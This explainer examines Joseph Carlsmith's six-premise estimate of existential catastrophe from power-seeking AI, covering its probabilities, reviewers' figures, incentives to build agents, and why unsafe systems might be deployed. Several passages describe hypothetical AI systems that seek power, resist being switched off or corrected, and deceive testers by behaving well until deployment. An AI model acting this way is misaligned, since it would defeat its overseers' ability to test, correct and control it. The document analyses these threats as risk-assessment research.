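# Social steps in stepwise estimates of AI existential risk: incentives, deployment and correction

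## How a stepwise estimate of AI catastrophe works

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of control over the future to machines would be another. Forecasters can't estimate the probability of such an event from past frequencies because it has never happened, so some use a stepwise estimate. They split the path to catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities.

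A much-discussed example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Carlsmith uses six steps, which he calls premises, to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Several of the premises concern people more than machines: whether people will have reason to build risky systems, whether they will use them despite doubts, and what they will do when something goes wrong.

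### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The arithmetic is easiest to see with trains. Suppose a commuter's first train runs late on 20 mornings out of 100. On those 20 mornings the commuter misses the connecting train 15 times, or 75% of the time. On the 80 punctual mornings the commuter still misses it 4 times, for other reasons. The 75% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened, and mathematicians write it with a vertical bar. The probability that the first train is late and the commuter then misses the connection is

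P(late and miss) = P(late) × P(miss | late) = 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15.

The second factor has to be the probability of missing the connection given that the first train is late. The commuter misses the connection on 19 of the 100 mornings, but multiplying 0.20 by 0.19 gives 0.038, about a quarter of the correct 0.15. The result is too low because 0.19 is an average over all mornings, and a late first train makes a missed connection likely. The 15% leaves out the four mornings when the commuter missed the connection even though the first train was on time, so it is a lower bound on the total probability of 19%.

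For a longer series of events the same reasoning gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

The disputes are over the numbers that people put into the rule, not the rule itself. One criticism is that forecasters who split an outcome into many steps tend to get too low a total.

### The systems in question

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not be good at everything, and it may consist of many smaller programs working together. Agentic planning means that the system uses a model of how the world works to make plans for pursuing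 its objectives, and then carries them out. Strategic awareness means that this model also covers the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the system's surroundings. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

A system can have one of these properties without another. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model does not count as a planner merely because it writes a good business plan on request, since writing a plan is different from choosing actions to achieve a goal.

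The properties matter because money, computing resources and continued operation are useful for almost any objective. An agent that understands its situation and has a faulty objective will therefore tend to have a reason to acquire and keep these forms of power, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up the way a capable agent might.

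Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. An employee who embezzles is misaligned in this sense, while one who gives a poor presentation only lacks skill. Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. That could do a lot of harm, but the system has not tried to gain anything or to resist correction. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or fought off attempts to remove it from the grid.

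A system is practically PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in this misaligned way on any input it will in fact receive. Full PS-alignment is much stricter, covering every physically possible input. Carlsmith builds his argument on the practical standard. Whether a system meets it depends partly on who uses the system and how, so human choices enter the estimate through its definitions, before anyone assigns a number. The same program might be practically PS-aligned in a closely watched laboratory but not when a customer connects it to a bank account, because the two settings expose it to different inputs and opportunities.

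### The six premises and their product

The table paraphrases the premises and gives Carlsmith's probabilities from April 2021. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true. The last column gives their running product.

| Premise | What it claims, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | Developers are able to build APS systems, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
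| 2. Incentives | There are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to develop than systems that lack this property but still look attractive enough to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Systems in use seek power in misaligned ways and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
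| 6. Catastrophe | That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is in 2021 dollars, and he compares it to the damage from roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. Many systems could together bring about the result in the fifth premise without any one of them being dominant, much as humans collectively decide the fate of chimpanzees although no single human rules over them.

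Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is easy to misread because it applies only if the first four premises are all true, a combination he gives 13.5%. His unconditional probability that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 is the 5.4% in the last column. His 65% for the fourth premise is also conditional. He writes that the probability of a high-impact failure "goes up a lot" once one assumes strong incentives and difficult alignment. Anyone who disputes the 65% has to imagine a world in which those assumptions already hold, which is harder than it sounds.

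The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so it changes in proportion to each one. A reader who doubles the probability of premise five to 80% and keeps the others gets about 10%. Giving any single premise 1% limits the total to at most 1%.

Carlsmith's total also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that follow instructions, and those in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power. Even for the power-seeking catastrophes he does consider, the product is a lower bound, for the same reason as in the train example: a dangerous system might escape from a laboratory without anyone choosing to release it, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he entered low and then high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to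 about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Revisions since 2021

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not give new numbers for the premises. His *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, from a talk given that March, is the best indication of what had changed. He told the audience that he had become more worried "especially for premises two through five", and that he had not settled on current estimates.

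The total can double through moderate increases on four premises, without a large change on any one. For illustration, if incentives go from 80% to 95%, alignment difficulty from 40% to 48%, high-impact failures from 65% to 77% and disempowerment from 40% to 48%, the total becomes 10.4%.

A version of Carlsmith's report less than half as long as the original appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad on the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The six premises and their 2070 deadline did not change. Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them directly from the chapter, adding labels and dropping the conditional wording for simplicity. The total did not change again either. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), Carlsmith's announcement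 of the chapter, quotes its conclusion, which puts the chance that he lives to see humanity permanently lose power to AI systems at "greater than 10%".

The April 2021 figures are therefore still the best ones for comparing premises, though their author came to think several of them were too low. The 65% for timelines was based on forecasts of AI progress available in early 2021, and what developers have built since then bears more on it than on the other five numbers.

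### Technical steps and social steps

Five of the six premises seem at first to be either technical or social. The truth of a technical premise depends mainly on what engineers can build and how it behaves, while that of a social premise depends mainly on what people, firms and governments choose to do. Timelines and alignment difficulty seem technical, and incentives, high-impact failures and disempowerment seem social. The sixth premise is neither, because it judges how bad it would be for humanity to have lost power. Someone who expected the machines to create a good future would give it a lower probability than Carlsmith's 95%.

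The reasons behind the numbers make it harder to sort the steps into social and technical ones. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the incentives premise is largely about engineering, although the premise appears to concern profit and rivalry. His doubt comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful for most of the tasks people want done. He more or less takes for granted that people will want to automate powerful tasks.

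Deployment fits least neatly into the premises. Whether anyone will release a system that may be unsafe is as social a question as any in the argument, and Carlsmith devotes a section of his report to it, but it has no premise of its own. In his introduction, the second premise covers incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems. In the final section, where he assigns the probabilities, he leaves out "and deploy".

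Premises three and four both depend partly on whether people would use unsafe systems. Premise three compares safe systems with unsafe ones that somebody would still be tempted to use, and how tempting those are depends on who is deciding. Carlsmith's reasons for caution about this premise include regulation, legal liability, public backlash and danger to the decision-makers themselves, along with the more technical point that ordinary testing should expose many problems early. Premise four concerns systems already in use, so anyone estimating its probability has to judge both whether unsafe systems will be released and whether the damage will then reach a trillion dollars. Two people can both estimate 65% while disagreeing about how likely each of those is.

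The wording of the premises also allows a forecaster to count the same consideration twice. Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but sees an even chance that companies will hold back any system they cannot verify. Halving the probability of either premise three or premise four to reflect this lowers the total to about 2.6%. Halving both counts the same restraint twice and lowers the total to 1.3%.

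Premise four can be read as a technical claim or a social one. In the short form that Thorstad uses, the premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. He treats this as a claim about how artificial agents behave, and objects on technical grounds that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it to the point of disempowering everybody. Carlsmith's explanation of his 65% estimate, however, is largely about people: whether they will have responded to earlier and smaller incidents, how cautious the least cautious developers are, and whether governments can coordinate. Both readings are fair, because the premise requires both that AI systems behave badly and that people fail to stop them.

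Disempowerment also depends on both the systems' capabilities and the human response, but these are even harder to separate here because the outcome depends on how capable the systems are compared with the people trying to stop them. A slow and quarrelsome response might be enough against a system that is poor at hiding and cannot easily copy itself, while a prompt and well-organised one might fail against a much stronger system. A low number for premise five could therefore reflect trust in governments or doubt about the systems' capabilities, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

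Carlsmith's premises don't divide cleanly into social and technical ones. His incentives figure is mostly about engineering, his alignment figure is partly about deployers, and his disempowerment figure is about both. The three premises that appear social multiply to 0.21 and the two that appear technical multiply to 0.26, but because of this overlap, the similar products don't show that he finds people and engineering about equally reassuring. To find out how much of his 5% estimate rests on human conduct, one has to go through the arguments for each number.

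### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Two other groups have also put numbers on these premises. Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to comment on a draft and give their own probabilities, which appear in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Twelve reviews are public, including ones by the philosophers David Wallace and Christian Tarsney and by an anonymous academic computer scientist; an economist wrote another but declined to publish it in that form. Two of the twelve reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares, had also given input on earlier stages of the project. By Carlsmith's account in March 2022, the invited reviewers' totals ran from "something very, very low" to 70% or 80%. The second group is 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasting questions, whom the forecasting company Good Judgment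 recruited in 2022 under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy. They completed nearly the same survey as the reviewers, with an added question about whether splitting the argument into stages distorts the result. As Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they also answered separate questions about when artificial general intelligence would arrive and whether it would cause an existential catastrophe. Their answers are useful partly because, as Carlsmith admits, the people he talks to most about AI risk are mostly people who already worry about it.

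## Incentives to build advanced AI agents

The second premise assumes that developers can build APS systems and can afford to. Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build them. His reasons for expecting these incentives and his reasons for doubt both mostly concern what machines that plan would be useful for.

### What counts as an incentive

Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" more broadly than most people would. In his example, people will pay a lot of money for tables, and the only way to make one, or the cheapest, is out of flammable wood. He would then say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much or more for fire-resistant ones. He repeats the point in a footnote beside the 80% figure.

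A company could likewise have a strong incentive to build an APS system without wanting a machine that plans or understands its own position. It might only want its drug trials designed, and find that the cheapest system able to do this well has those properties. The premise can therefore hold even if customers don't want agents, because it depends on what engineers build when they try to meet the demand for useful work.

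Carlsmith gives 80% to the premise that the relevant actors will have strong incentives, "especially on a widespread scale", to build APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The figure is easy to misquote as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which people had already done by 2021. Carlsmith counts the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero as agentic planners, along with various self-driving cars, as far as he understood them. He expects non-APS systems to play a key part in the economy either way, and the premise is false only if they are "basically the only game in town".

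Carlsmith doesn't say how strong an incentive has to be. A forecaster who thinks a billion dollars a year of investment is enough will give a higher probability than one who has in mind a large share of the economy. The answer also depends on timing. Companies might want APS systems badly today but lose interest by the time they can build them, because some other kind of system has become cheaper. Or the incentives might arrive only after other systems have taken over most skilled work, which would be very different from the situation Carlsmith describes. He concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and this one is among the harder ones to settle.

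### The grounds for 80%

Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of planning. Selling a new product, running an experiment or winning a war means choosing actions by their likely effects, often in an unfamiliar situation with little room for trial and error. Many smaller tasks within these projects, like gathering information or dividing up a budget, also involve choosing actions this way. Strategic awareness helps because a system working towards business, political or military aims needs to recognise the sources of power available to it. He extends the argument to systems that only give advice. A forecasting program might do better if it planned what data to collect and which lines of reasoning to follow, even if humans decided how to act on the forecast.

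The available training techniques may also lead developers to build agents. Training a separate system for each task may be impractical because many useful tasks have little training data. It may be more efficient to train one system with a broad understanding of the world, so that it learns new tasks quickly, and then adapt it to particular jobs. The best way to build such a system might be to train it to plan. Strategic awareness could also be hard to avoid, because developers train models on enormous quantities of internet text, from which the models can learn about their own situation.

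The properties might also emerge without anybody intending them. A system trained only to predict text could begin making plans internally if planning helped it predict, and its designers might be unable to tell. It could work out strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless. Several interacting programs might together behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to.

These grounds partly depend on each other. Carlsmith notes that planning is more likely to emerge without being designed in if it is very useful, so any reason to doubt its usefulness is also a reason to think it less likely to emerge by accident. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" to learn that APS systems had no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

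### Where the doubt comes from

Carlsmith is wary of his own intuitions about usefulness. People have often argued that a machine will need the same ability humans use to do a task, and his impression is that they have usually been wrong. When he wrote, AI systems could to some degree write complex code and play the strategy game StarCraft, which one might have expected to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether they planned. Self-driving cars worked without much big-picture understanding. Collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense, may therefore do most of the valuable work.

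The premise can still be true if the work is divided among specialised systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, and another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical. A further program breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Only the combination pursues the goal of maximising the company's earnings within the law, and he counts it as a strategically aware planner. Modularity is a reason to doubt the premise only if the combined system is not an APS system. Humans could also perform some of the steps, including oversight, which might keep the whole from being fully automated. He thinks it plausible that companies would come under pressure to remove these people as the machines got faster.

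Ben Garfinkel, who suggested an example of this kind to Carlsmith, also gave the incentives premise 80%, but his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* make that number harder to interpret. He points out that individuals don't perform most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many separate pieces of software. He would bet that much of this modularity will survive automation. If it does, dangerous behaviour might come from how people connect the models and have little to do with how they trained each one, and keeping humans involved would seem a more promising safeguard. He is more optimistic about such a world.

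Carlsmith agreed that such a world would be less worrying. In his replies on the Open Philanthropy form, he compared a modular system to Google, which is an agent in some sense but does not behave like a very large human. He also thought that much of the difficult thinking would still happen inside the modules, and that developers would understand it poorly. Two forecasters can therefore both give this premise 80% while one pictures a single powerful agent and the other something like an automated corporation. They ought to disagree about the later premises, but we can infer little about whether they will from their agreement on this one.

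Carlsmith suggests that developers might avoid APS systems for non-technical reasons, either because the systems are dangerous or because a machine with these properties might deserve moral consideration. He warns that not everyone will give these concerns equal weight. He mentions neither concern when explaining the 20%.

### Lower and higher estimates

Four of the outside reviewers gave 50% or less. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 20%, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave 50%. Their main objections to the report only partly explain these figures.

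Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness an APS system must have. That would fit a low probability for the incentives premise, since the stricter the definition, the fewer jobs will need a system that meets it. But incentives were not a main target of his review. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad mentions financial and sociopolitical challenges to the premise among the ways to resist Carlsmith's argument. Such challenges would concern society more directly than Carlsmith's own doubts do.

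One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, suggested that demand for machine-learning products might slow down. This is the most plainly economic reason any of the four gave. The other anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, was hesitant about the definition of APS systems and wanted more discussion of the technologies that would surround them. Nanda's main criticisms were about timelines, deployment and early warnings, and none of them explains the 50%.

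Among the superforecasters whose reviews are public, the lowest figures for the incentives premise were 20%, 30% and 40%. The forecaster who gave 20% also put only 15% on APS systems becoming possible by 2070, so the low figure may reflect general scepticism about the technology. This forecaster's numbers are also weak evidence because Carlsmith adjusted four of the other answers, which the original data had listed as 0.01%, to fit the text of the review. The 30% came from a forecaster with AI expertise who put 70% on APS systems becoming possible and 80% on high-impact failures if the first three premises hold, so this forecaster's doubt was specifically about incentives.

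As a group, however, the superforecasters gave incentives a final median of 90%, above Carlsmith's 80%, although their probability of catastrophe was much lower than his. Two of them had put incentives at 100% and still estimated the total risk at practically zero.

The incentives premise has limited influence on the total. If Carlsmith's other five numbers stay fixed, using Thorstad's 20% for this premise lowers the total from 5.1% to 1.3%, and using Nanda's 50% lowers it to 3.2%. Certainty about incentives raises it only to 6.4%. Most of the difference between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's totals comes from their other estimates. If Thorstad had been certain about incentives and kept his other answers, his total would have risen from about 0.00002% to about 0.0001%.

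Carlsmith also wrote a shorter version of the argument that leaves incentives out. In it he lowered the probability of the alignment-difficulty premise from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives an unsafe system is less likely to tempt anyone into using it. The two versions together imply a figure for a world in which incentives are weak. If *x* is the probability of the alignment premise in that world, then

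0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x* = 0.35,

which gives *x* = 0.15. The inputs are rough, and a small change in the 35% would move *x* a long way. Still, Carlsmith evidently didn't think that weak incentives would remove the danger, only that they would make dangerous systems less attractive.

### AI agents on the market in 2026

Companies now sell AI agents to the general public. In 2025 OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, fill in forms and carry out other multistep tasks for users.

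Agentic planning is the part of the APS definition that these products most clearly meet. An agent that finds a product, compares sellers and completes the purchase is choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal. Carlsmith's definition sets no conditions on the internal algorithm, so a system can qualify even if the language model inside it is only predicting text. Its behaviour has to be close enough to planning that one can predict it by treating the system as a planner. The system doesn't need lasting goals of its own and can qualify even if it plans only after receiving a task.

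Strategic awareness is harder to establish. A system must use an understanding of how AI systems might gain or lose power when making its plans. Being able to explain this, as a modern language model can, is not enough. Successfully ordering groceries doesn't show whether a system plans with that understanding.

The errands that these companies advertise don't establish advanced capability either. Shopping and form-filling don't bring real power, and Carlsmith also requires a system to automate almost fully the tasks that do. The underlying models can do far more than run errands, but one has to judge this from their performance in research, engineering and security. Carlsmith also told Garfinkel that he meant to measure capability against the world as it was when he wrote. A system could therefore count as advanced even if everyone's defences had since improved enough to deny it much power.

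Consumer agents are good evidence about the reason Carlsmith weighted most heavily, though they are not clear examples of APS systems. In 2021 he observed that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and suggested that this might be a clue to which systems would be in demand. By the same reasoning, the arrival of consumer agents is a clue that agents will be in demand. Companies expect people to pay for software that acts for them, and at least some people do. This makes it hard to defend an estimate of 20% or 30% by arguing that planning has little commercial use. A forecaster could still defend a low number by reading "strategic awareness" strictly, or by expecting a cheaper kind of system to win the market before APS systems become feasible.

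The sales evidence is also limited, because a ChatGPT subscription covers much besides the agent and a company may run a popular service at a loss. Even so, an estimate near the superforecasters' 90% now looks more reasonable than Carlsmith's original 80%.

### Is a high number technological determinism?

Someone can assign 90% to the incentives premise without accepting technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own course and that human decisions do little to alter it. People don't act on every strong incentive they have, so they could still decide not to build advanced AI agents.

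Carlsmith himself gives several examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents helped to significantly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Fewer states have acquired and used nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. People have held back from human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. He presents these as impressions, not careful histories, and they are imperfect guides to AI. Nuclear power is perhaps the closest parallel, since it had great commercial value, and much of the restraint there came after accidents. But all of these examples count against the idea that a profitable or powerful technology must spread as far as it can.

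A footnote in his report quotes a stronger view from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who holds that the free market creates demand for AI that acts and not merely AI that advises. Branwen grants that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of such agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Even this view leaves open whether people will give in to that pressure.

Determinism is more likely to come from a gap between the premises. No premise directly covers whether people will build APS systems once they have strong incentives to do so. The alignment premise compares systems that developers could build, and the premise about high-impact failures concerns systems already in use. A forecaster who expects humanity not to build APS systems at all therefore has to lower the probability of the failures premise for the estimate to reflect that expectation. Carlsmith's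 explanation of his 65% for that premise doesn't discuss a general decision not to build them, and elsewhere he acknowledges assuming that at least some people will "barrel ahead anyway". Readers worried about determinism have more reason to question that assumption than the 80% for incentives.

The incentives also depend partly on policy. In the table example, a fire code with heavy penalties would change what carpenters have reason to make, even if buyers wanted tables as much as before. Governments could similarly discourage AI agents through liability law, licensing or a ban, or encourage them by paying for military systems. Competition between developers also affects incentives, since it can make caution more expensive. Carlsmith's 80% is best read as a forecast that pressures like today's will last until APS systems are feasible, combined with a judgement that planning is useful. Almost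 all of his stated doubt is about whether planning is useful. Someone who thinks governments might make these systems unprofitable within the next few decades therefore has a reason to give a lower number. Carlsmith barely addresses this possibility in his explanation, and the arrival of agents on the market does not rule it out.

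## Whether unsafe systems will be deployed

Carlsmith begins his discussion of deployment with an objection to his own argument. Even if safe AI systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, it doesn't follow that anyone will use the unsafe ones, and people should be more careful the more harm a failure could do. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, especially after the first few accidents, rather than die in crashes all the time.

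He thinks the same holds for ordinary AI products. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, the robots will probably fail to make much money rather than kill large numbers of cats. Safety failures can also be expensive for a company. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A bad enough failure could also harm the decision-makers and their families, as a leaked doomsday virus would harm the people who made it.

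Carlsmith accepts most of this, and concludes that the main worry is systems that behave well enough to be worth a lot of money and seek power only in circumstances that nobody tested. He is less worried about openly misbehaving systems because few people would want them. A company deciding whether to release an AI system may have seen only good behaviour from it, whereas everyone could see that Boeing's planes had crashed.

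### The decision to deploy

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system moves from the laboratory or testing environment into a position of real-world influence, even if that influence is indirect, as when people follow the system's instructions. He treats deployment as a single moment, like a product launch, although it is often gradual. For example, OpenAI gave a few people early access to its language model GPT-3, then offered wider but still limited access.

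He then imagines a group of decision-makers, perhaps at a company or in a government, who have a finished APS system. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or abandon it. He stipulates that the system is practically PS-misaligned, so it will seek power if they deploy it, and asks why they would deploy it. He answers that their decision depends on what they believe about the system's safety and which costs and benefits they count.

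Decision-makers' beliefs about a system's safety depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are, and how closely their tests resemble real use. They also depend on whether the system has deceived them, whether they have met such problems before, and how well they reason in general. Their reasons to deploy might include profit, power, prestige, curing diseases, the excitement of discovery, and matching or beating a competitor. Their reasons against might include poor sales of an unreliable product, legal and reputational costs, danger to themselves, and concern for everyone else.

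Carlsmith presents the model as a diagram without numbers, but one can write it as an inequality. Let *q* be the probability the decision-makers give to the system being misaligned, and *V* the value they place on each outcome. They deploy if

(1 − *q*) × *V*(deploy, aligned) + *q* × *V*(deploy, misaligned) > *V*(best alternative).

Decision-makers may think a misaligned system is worth deploying. They might expect to profit before anything goes wrong, or to contain the damage when it does.

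Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from releasing a system if it is aligned and to lose $40 billion if it isn't. Another year of work would produce a version the company knows to be safe, but the delay would reduce the gain to $6 billion. If *q* is the company's estimate of the probability that the current system is misaligned, releasing it now looks better when 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* is greater than 6, or when *q* is below 8%. A company that puts the risk at 5% will therefore release the system. The system is misaligned by assumption, but 5% may have been a reasonable estimate given the evidence available.

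### Externalities and competition

The company in this example counts only its own losses. A failure at the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise would cost the world $1 trillion. If the company had to pay all of that, it would release the system only if *q* were below about 0.4%. If *q* is between 0.4% and 8%, the company expects to gain from release only because other people would bear most of the loss.

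Carlsmith mainly compares the deployment of unsafe AI to climate change, where most of the harm from emissions falls on people other than the emitter. Economists call such harms externalities. Carlsmith notes that emitting carbon does the emitter only small, delayed harm, while a catastrophic AI failure could kill the person who approved the release. But any one release may add very little to the risk of such a failure, so even a self-interested executive may reasonably discount it, though small risks from many releases can add up. Carlsmith also thinks some people would knowingly accept a real chance of their own death, since people have risked their lives for power, glory, national victory and scientific discovery.

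Competition makes waiting more expensive. If a rival is about to launch, the company's delayed version might be worth $1 billion instead of $6 billion, and the company would accept a risk of up to 18%, rather than 8%, to release immediately. The rival faces the same calculation, so each company's willingness to take risks gives the others a reason to take more, until some drop out.

Carlsmith then concedes that this may not happen. Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, but there has been no race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have "raised the 'bottom' sufficiently high". In the example, a regulator that made the company pay more of the outside losses would push the 8% down towards 0.4%. We therefore can't infer how unsafe the winning product will be from the existence of a race. That depends on whether AI will have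 anything like a drug regulator by the time developers can build APS systems.

### The number of actors

Carlsmith expects that after the first company or government builds APS systems, more and more companies and governments will become able to do the same, unless somebody works to prevent it. They will differ in caution, and one careless company or government may be enough to cause a serious failure.

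To see how quickly this matters, suppose that each actor has a 5% chance of deploying an unsafe system, independently of the others. The chance that a given actor doesn't do so is 0.95, so the chance that none of *n* actors does is 0.95ⁿ, and

P(at least one unsafe deployment) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of deploying an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one actor, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. To keep the total at 5% with thirty actors, each actor's chance would have to be about 0.17%, or one in 600. The same arithmetic applies to one company that makes ten separate release decisions, each with a 5% chance of error.

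This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false. Developers read the same research and use similar tests. Carlsmith points out that they also face the same alignment problem, so if it turns out to be easy, it will be easy for nearly everyone. Suppose they all rely on one testing method, which has a 90% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each actor has a 1% chance of deploying an unsafe system, and if it isn't, each has a 41% chance. The average for each actor is still 5%, but the chance that at least one fails is much lower than if their failures were independent. A shared rule instead reduces every actor's chance directly. The table compares the three cases, using a rule that cuts each actor's chance to 1%.

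| Number of actors | Independent, 5% each | Shared testing method, 5% each on average | Shared rule, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 33% | 26% |

Shared knowledge can cause many actors to fail at once, which the table doesn't show. The expected number of unsafe deployments among thirty actors is 1.5 whether they are independent or share a method. With the shared method, most of these come in the one case in ten where the method is unsound. About twelve actors then deploy unsafe systems together, which is harder to recover from than an isolated failure. Shared rules have a different weakness, because some actors may escape them. If the rule covers twenty-five actors and leaves five at the original 5%, the chance of at least one unsafe deployment is 40%, compared with 26% if it covers all thirty.

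Competition also makes the actors less independent, but in a way that increases the risk. A careless company that deploys early and does well gives cautious companies a reason to lower their standards.

If thirty developers hold similar systems and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger, the first to release will tend to be one that underestimated it. This can happen even if the estimates are right on average. Carlsmith compares this selection effect to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction and overpay.

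The likely number of actors is disputed. The anonymous software engineer among Carlsmith's reviewers thought the comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it is less reassuring about the risk itself, since the calculation gives a high total with thirty actors and 40% with only ten.

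### Systems that pass their tests

Even careless actors will usually test a system before relying on it, and will not release one that is obviously useless. To be useful, a system has to understand what people want, follow instructions sensibly and refrain from hacking its own reward system. Carlsmith thinks these requirements rule out many unsafe systems but make the remaining ones more tempting to deploy, because testing has shown how much they can do.

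He illustrates this with a hypothetical breed of chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be considerably more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can produce vaccine designs, cancer cures, clean-energy prototypes and excellent military or political strategies, but they don't care about being helpful and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. When a pandemic begins, everybody knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, and some people want to use them despite the danger. Politicians and companies that refuse their help start losing to those that accept it. As people rely on the chimpanzees for more tasks, the chimpanzees get opportunities to take power that they never had in the laboratory.

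The analogy shows that people might knowingly use a dangerous system. It can't show how likely this is with AI, because Carlsmith assumes the two most disputed points, that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance and that nothing safer can do the same work. The second assumption matters because few people would open the cages if ordinary software could design the vaccine.

Testing might also fail to reveal the danger, because the world changes, the system may learn after its release, and developers who don't understand how it works can't predict its behaviour on every input. A system could therefore behave well throughout testing and still behave badly in use without being deceptive.

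Deception would make the problem worse. A strategically aware system with long-term objectives could gain influence by being deployed, so it would have a reason to behave well during testing whatever its objectives were. If an unsafe system knew what the testers wanted, it would pass the same tests as a safe one, and developers would learn little from the results.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that such deception will succeed. Developers know it is possible, other AI systems may help to detect it, and he expects weaker systems to show crude forms of it first, like the lies of small children, though catching those is poor preparation for catching the lies of a much cleverer adult. In explaining his 40% estimate for alignment difficulty, he calls deception "a fairly specific behavior" that requires a particular pattern of incentives, and says he is unsure how common it will be. Overconfidence and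 competition could also lead to unsafe deployment, so his case for it doesn't depend on deception.

### Bias and unattractive systems

Neel Nanda objected that Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relies too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and pays too little attention to bias. Carlsmith does call the framework a toy model, and notes that real decision-makers need not calculate expected values. He also lists the quality of their reasoning among the factors that shape their beliefs. His model therefore allows for bias, but he doesn't ask whether bias would tend to make deployment more or less likely.

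Biased risk estimates could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the company should release its system only if the risk is below 8%. If the evidence supports 15%, but a team that has spent two years on the project persuades itself that the figure is 5%, the company will release the system, which is the wrong decision by its own standards, even without a rival or an externality. Bias could also make people too cautious, for example after a frightening accident. Nanda's objection is therefore a reason to be less certain about deployment, and it raises the estimate only if optimism is the more common error among people who build these systems. That seems likely to me, given how much they stand to gain.

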